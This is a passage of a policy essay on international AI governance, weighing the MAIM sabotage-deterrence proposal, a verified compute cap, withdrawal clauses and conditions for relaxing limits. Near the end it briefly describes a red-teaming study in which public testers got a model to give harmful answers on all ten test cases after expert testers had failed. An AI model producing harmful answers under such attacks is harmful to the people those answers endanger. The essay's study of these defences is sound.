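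In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a less formal arrangement, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The plan, as Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, starts from the claim that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. According to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, rivals could not trust that country to hold back, so they would threaten to wreck its project before it finished. They could start with covert interference in training runs and escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion",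 in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

A basic version of MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make governments more willing to accept inspections, which could reassure a rival that might otherwise attack. On their account, deterrence could lead to an agreement as well as enforce one.

**Can states detect the trigger?** MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that fully automated AI research is about the latest point at which a rival could react, and that a foreign government would struggle to tell that it was approaching. The plan is also partly circular, because states are supposed to gain access to each other's projects by threatening sabotage, but need that access to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's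 progress is harder than the plan's designers admit.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas automated research may look like any other work in a data centre.

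MIRI would set the trigger for a response earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. A compute cap does much the same. Governments could still argue about whether a hidden cluster existed, but they would no longer have to agree on how close its owner was to superintelligence.

Sabotage probably wouldn't stop a project for long, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can go back to an earlier one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't halt them. If delay isn't enough to deter a government, its rival will be tempted to threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, which is far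 more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project even if no attack came. Delay is more useful under a compute cap than MIRI's objection implies, because the honest side needs time to restart its own training. An attack that delayed the violator by three months would give the honest side three more months to respond.

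**Would it start a war?** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that most past sabotage happened in wartime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the doctrine works only if both governments already believe in it. A leader who didn't know that a training run would provoke an attack couldn't be deterred, and might take the attack for the start of a war.

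Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing also raises the risk of escalation, but still count escalation as a drawback of deterrence. The reply is a stronger argument against letting the race continue than for adding strikes to a working agreement, where a government that suspects cheating can restart its own training before resorting to strikes.

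In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block its missiles. If he is right, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power, and its rivals would have less reason to attack its data centres in desperation. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent could still strike.

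MAIM also requires companies to protect their models well enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but badly enough for a rival state to watch and damage the project. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it achieves less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurances, to threats of preventive war. Under a verified cap, the parties could protect their data centres from outsiders and still let inspectors in, which seems safer than leaving the centres vulnerable on purpose.

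### Mistakes and pretexts

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Evidence about a hidden data centre could be as misleading. Suppose one suspicious building in 100 hides a forbidden cluster, and a test flags 90% of the buildings that hide one but also 5% of those that don't. A flagged building has only a 15% chance of hiding a cluster. A second positive result raises the chance to 77% and a third to 98%, but only if the tests are independent, so three reports that trace back to one informant count as one.

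Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the prospect of losing a project deters a government whoever causes the loss. That may be true of deterrence, but the victim of an attack will still want someone to blame. Mueller points out that cyberattacks and sabotage can be hard to attribute. An accidental data centre fire could look like an attack, and the victim could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

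The MIRI clause requires a public explanation and a review to prevent abuse. But the acting state judges its own evidence, and the review comes after the damage and is subject to the same veto. An independent fact-finding panel, like the one that could decide challenge inspections, would be a better safeguard if it had to rule before any attack. A government might not wait for the ruling in an emergency, but it would at least have to explain why.

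### Countries outside the agreement

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months, and that a joint pause without wider enforcement would gain a couple of years. The six-month estimate is still consistent with the seven-month American lead that Finke uses, though in Gan's main example catching up takes longer than the length of the lead.

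The second is harder to check, because it depends on countries whose developers have never been near the frontier. Those countries do have hardware. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 18% of AI computing power, or some 3.6 million H100-equivalents, is outside the United States and China. American companies own many of those chips and Chinese companies rent about a million abroad, so both governments could restrict much of this hardware through their own firms. But a developer would need only 16,000 chips to exceed even a loose cap within a year.

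Better algorithms would help outsiders too. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁷-FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take around 3,500 H100-equivalents for a year, which would cost about $110 million at MIRI's price. A couple of years is therefore a plausible guess. It could be too long if American and Chinese researchers moved abroad to continue their work, or too short if a ban on large runs slowed the whole field.

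The MIRI draft uses access to chips as both a penalty and a reward. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement, but would normally allow chip sales among themselves. Outside countries could still rent monitored chips inside member countries. If this did not put enough pressure on them, the parties could stop renting them chips or block their access to AI models.

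Supply controls would work best on countries that have few chips and no way to make them. Cutting off AI services is a weaker threat while companies keep publishing strong models, because an excluded country can download and run them. A ban could also convince a wavering government that it needs its own AI industry. Guaranteed access to the best permitted models, at a fixed price for ten years or more, might bring in more countries than the threat of a ban.

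Many governments would still object that the United States and China were imposing a hierarchy. The two would write the rules, keep most of the chips and claim a right to attack countries that had never signed. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't create obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it.

India made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it never joined because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. After India tested a device in 1974, the main exporters restricted nuclear sales. The restrictions may have slowed India, but India tested again in 1998, and ten years later the exporters granted it an exemption.

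In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling civilian and military uses of AI apart, for example through distinct hardware. They think traditional arms control suits AI badly because these uses overlap so much. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. The plan shows how a small group could use its control of the market to set rules for everyone, though it doesn't limit training.

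A compute cap would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the two leading powers would accept the same training limit as everyone else. However, they would keep their existing models and most of the world's chips. Giving other members a vote on amendments that affect them would partly answer the objection that this is unfair, but it would slow decisions.

### Leaving the agreement

Most arms control treaties let a country leave after a few months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The MIRI draft uses the same wording but requires much more of a country that leaves.

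| Agreement | Notice | What a leaving state must do | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Explain its reasons | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| 1972 missile-defence treaty | 6 months | Explain its reasons | The United States left in 2002 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Explain its reasons | Nobody has left |
| New START | 3 months | Explain its reasons | Russia suspended its participation instead |
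| MIRI draft | 12 months | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Never in force |

During the 12 months, inspectors would certify that the departing state could no longer train or run dangerous AI. The state could still face Protective Actions afterwards. Meeting this requirement would mean the United States surrendering or disabling most of its roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. No American government would do that, and the other Council member couldn't force it to. If a great power withdrew, the clause would mainly give the remaining parties a year's warning and a legal argument for responding.

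Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options: renewable chip licences, data centres in other countries, and a switch with which each country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. The first two are also part of Plan A. A licence seems safer than a permanent switch, because the parties could restore it after a mistake. But either would tempt a government to shut down its rival's AI in a crisis over Taiwan, and would be an obvious target for hackers.

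A verified agreement can weaken without any party formally leaving, as New START did. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries agreed to shortly before the treaty was due to expire in 2021. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

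Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the limits on numbers but let no inspectors in. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in return, while also staying within the limits. An AI agreement would need matching responses of this kind, but this one didn't bring Russia back. American officials later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, but they could no longer check. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

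The limits probably survived the suspension because satellites could still monitor missile silos and submarine bases, and a large build-up takes years. A data centre can switch from inference to training much faster, and satellites wouldn't detect the change. Three years without inspections would be longer than any response window in Gan's main example. The MIRI draft has no clause on suspension, so a power could refuse inspectors without giving notice or handing over any chips. The parties could close this gap by treating 30 days without inspections as notice of withdrawal. They should also expect a dispute unrelated to AI to cause the break.

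### When the limits should loosen

The parties also need a way to relax the cap once it has served its purpose. Finke surveyed comparable treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He separates relaxation conditions, which raise the compute limit, from termination conditions, which end the agreement.

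Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of priority. The first is accuracy, meaning that a condition tracks whether the dangers have really fallen, even when companies try to game it. The second is sovereignty, or how much freedom the condition leaves each state. The third is verifiability, meaning that the parties can tell when someone has met the condition. The fourth is precedent, or whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

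| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None set in advance | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
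| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects of AI. An expert council could judge it, or the parties could agree on specific tests. One test might require a capable model that skilled attackers can't trick into producing harmful answers. Finke describes a study in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model, and none broke through on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relaxed the cap after the first result would have acted too early.

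The medium accuracy rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke himself says that an incident-free period under the cap wouldn't show that development without the cap was safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would need to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the deal by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because he wants states to have time to respond if an outsider starts building one.

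Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, an odd precedent because Japan left that treaty by giving notice.

The larger difficulty comes after five years, when a government that wants to resume training can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the agreement end, whether or not AI has become safer. Finke ranks accuracy first, but he falls back on a fixed time limit, which he rates low on accuracy. If the existing cap stayed in force until the parties agreed on new conditions, a government that wanted to race would have to withdraw openly. But other governments would find it harder to sign a deal with no end date, and China might fear that an American veto would keep it behind indefinitely. A compromise would be to raise the cap by a small, fixed amount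 each year after the fifth, unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged or raise it faster.
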